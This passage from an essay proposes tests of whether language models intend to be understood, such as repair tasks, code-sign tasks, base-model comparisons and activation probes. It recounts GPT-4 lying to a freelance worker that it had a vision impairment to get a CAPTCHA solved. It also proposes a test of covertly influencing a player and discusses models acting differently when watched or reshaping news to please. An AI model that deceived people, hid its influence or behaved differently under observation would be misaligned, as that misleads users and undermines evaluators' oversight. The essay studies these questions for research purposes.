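*Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) includes a game in which a player gives a clue to a picture and scores only if some, but not all, of the other players guess it. Two players had read stories that the others had not, so clues from those stories could work well. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was told who had read the stories, its written reasoning scored 0.96 for awareness of this shared knowledge. When it was not told, the score fell to 0.05. Yet it still used the stories in 83 per cent of its clues, and those clues earned slightly more points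 than when it had been told, 6.0 compared with 5.4.

Ahuja and colleagues conclude that the stories influenced Gemini's clues without Gemini realising why the stories were useful. GPT-5 behaved more like a player who must know that knowledge is shared before using it. When it was not told that another player had read the stories, it used them in 20 per cent of its clues instead of 93 per cent, and its points fell from 4.8 to 1.2. But it did not infer on its own that the other player had read them.

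### Understanding without a reward

In experiments with children, Grosse and colleagues found that the children did not repair their requests when an adult understood them but didn't hand over the object. When the adult misunderstood, the children made different repairs depending on whether the adult had mistaken which object they meant or what they were trying to do.

In a proposed version for models, the model explains to a partner where to put some samples and earns a point when she presses a button. She repeats the instruction correctly, but the button is broken. A model that intends to be understood may also aim for the point, so it might report the fault or ask somebody else for help, but it has no reason to explain the instruction again. Researchers should therefore count new explanations separately from other attempts to earn the point.

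The control condition reverses the partner's response. She says "Got it, thanks!" and presses a working button, but then repeats the instruction incorrectly. A model that reacts to the usual signs of success will stop, as will one whose goal is the result, but a model whose goal is to be understood will correct her.

It's hard to know what counts as a reward for a model. A point awarded in a prompt may not work as one, so researchers could first train the model to get the button pressed. For an ordinary chatbot, the partner's approval may be a better reward, because preference training rewards approval. In another version of the test, the partner could understand some bad news fully but be annoyed by it. If the model then changed the news to please her, it would be putting her approval ahead of her understanding.

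### Influence that has to go unnoticed

The last test is a proposal based on the dinner guest who moves her empty glass but doesn't want the host to realise why.

Suppose a model is helping Mia in a treasure hunt. It can tell her which folder to open, or it can move that folder to the top of her screen without telling her. In the test condition, she loses the prize if she realises she had help. In the control condition, help is allowed and both methods work equally well. A model that understands the difference should move the folder in the test condition and avoid mentioning it afterwards. If it usually tells her which folder to open in the control condition, it may prefer to be open about what it wants her to do.

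A harmless game is the best setting for this test, because in a more serious one a model might refuse to hide its influence, or prefer to be open, only because developers trained it to be honest. Successful concealment would show that the model knows what makes an intention recognisable, which it would need to know to have the full communicative intention. It wouldn't show that the model wants people to understand it, since a skilled manipulator can also conceal its influence.

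*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts an early safety test in which GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. The worker jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its private reasoning that it should not reveal this, and told him it had a vision impairment. The paper suggests that such behaviour may challenge the claim that language models can't form communicative intentions, even though people had set the goal.

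But although GPT-4 hid that it was an AI, it asked for help openly and needed the worker to recognise the request. That made it more like a liar than like the guest with the glass. It may also have imitated one of the many stories in which a robot pretends to be human.

The picture game that Ahuja and colleagues used doesn't test this kind of concealment either, because the player hides her meaning from some listeners but wants at least one to recognise it. The models often failed even at this partial concealment. Without shared stories, every other player guessed the picture from 75 per cent of GPT-5's clues and 59 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

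### Other reasons a model might pass

A model's training data may include papers and textbooks that describe the experiments with children, and a model that recognises the design can give the expected response. Replacing a cup with a computer file won't prevent this, just as new names didn't prevent models from treating altered false-belief stories like the originals. Researchers should include trials that look like the usual test but require a different response. For example, the partner might call this year's report "last year's" as a joke she has already shared with the model. If the model corrects her, it has recognised the pattern of the test without understanding what she meant.

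Some models may also correct any error they see. To test this, researchers could have the partner deliver the right file but make an unrelated mistake, such as giving the wrong capital of Australia. If a model corrects the unrelated mistake in 65 of 100 trials (another invented figure), correcting 70 of 100 misunderstandings tells us little about whether it wants to be understood. A small penalty for each extra message would reduce habitual corrections, but it might also stop a model that cared only a little about being understood from correcting misunderstandings.

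A model told to confirm shared understanding, as some of Hernandez and Wilson's pairs were, might correct a harmless misunderstanding only because of that instruction. Researchers should therefore leave the instruction out, and check whether the model still makes such corrections when told simply to finish the task quickly. Developers also train chatbots to be helpful, and these steps can't remove the effects of that training.

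Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) found that models wrote longer messages when they had an audience and used a more varied vocabulary under observation. Researchers could hide a few test trials in a long, ordinary task and compare versions that do and don't mention monitoring. If a model corrects misunderstandings only when the task mentions monitoring, it may be trying to make a good impression.

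### Codes, base models and filtered training

Biologists have a similar difficulty with animals' inherited responses. Townsend and colleagues cite James Hurford's view that an animal's calls should count as voluntary only if the circumstances that prompt them are too complicated for its genes to have fixed the response. A language model may likewise be giving a response it learned from its training text, so researchers need to test it in circumstances that the text could hardly have covered.

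One test could give the model and its partner an invented code with a dozen signs for objects, places and movements, but none for "no" or "I meant". To correct a misunderstanding, the model would have to find its own way of using the signs. People can do the same task for comparison. *Private Etymology* describes experiments in which partners who can't use words create signs while considering what the other knows. A model might still translate the code into English and follow its English habits, so the task needs to be new as well as the signs.

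Researchers could also compare a chatbot with its base model, which has learned only to predict text. If both correct misunderstandings equally often, preference training probably didn't create the behaviour. This would fit the imitation account without proving it, since a model that predicts text may also learn what writers are trying to achieve. If only the chatbot corrects misunderstandings, researchers would still have to ask whether its training rewarded understanding or just the kind of reply that raters like. The base model must be trained without instruction examples, unlike the one that Ettinger and colleagues built.

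The most demanding remedy is to remove repair dialogues, conversations in which a speaker corrects a misunderstanding, from the training text. Researchers could train two small models on almost the same text, removing every repair dialogue for one and an equal number of other conversations for the other. If the model without repair dialogues still learned to correct a partner who had misunderstood it, it would have done so without examples to imitate, which would be the best behavioural evidence against the imitation account.

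People often correct each other in novels, interviews and online arguments, so any filter meant to remove these corrections from the training data would miss some. A small model might also fail to correct misunderstandings because it couldn't follow the conversation. Even a capable model's failure would be hard to interpret, because children also hear people correct misunderstandings and might not learn to do it otherwise.

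### The perfect imitator

No set of behavioural tests can rule out a perfect imitator, a system that has no aim of being understood but behaves in every possible situation exactly as someone with that aim would. Such a system would pass all five tests in any code. Unfamiliar settings expose only imitators that rely on the situation resembling their training text.

This objection is less troubling once we consider how the system would work. Block's enormous table of replies could behave like this, but no real network has room for such a table. To succeed in settings nobody has described, a network would have to work out what its partner took it to mean, compare this with what it was trying to convey, and choose words that reduced the difference. If we define a communicative intention by its causes and effects, as Bonard does, a state that did all this would be very close to one.

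A defender of the imitation account could reply that the model works all this out on behalf of a character. A novelist also knows when one character has misunderstood another and what the other would say, but she doesn't want anything from either of them.

Researchers can look inside the model to test this reply. In the experiment with the March report, they could train a probe to detect when the partner has misunderstood the model, then change the model's activations so that it represents her as having understood. If the model's corrections fell from 70 to about 10 in 100, the state the probe found must help cause them. If they stayed the same, the model may have been correcting the wrong words rather than the misunderstanding. Changing the activations is necessary because, as Kwon found, a model can represent an intention without acting on it.

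The next step would be to compare the model's own conversations with its continuations of a transcript of two strangers talking. The kind of knowledge a novelist has would be useful in both. The imitation account would be harder to defend if researchers found a further state that was active only when the model was conveying its own message, lasted until the partner had understood, and also controlled the model's use of tools. For example, this state might make a shopping assistant hold an order until the customer had understood its question. Finding no such state would be weaker evidence for imitation, since the researchers' methods might have missed it.

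Internal evidence could also distinguish two models that behave identically. One may correct its partner because it expects a reward for doing so, and the other because the partner has misunderstood it. If researchers suppressed whatever state represents the expected reward, only the first model should stop correcting its partner.
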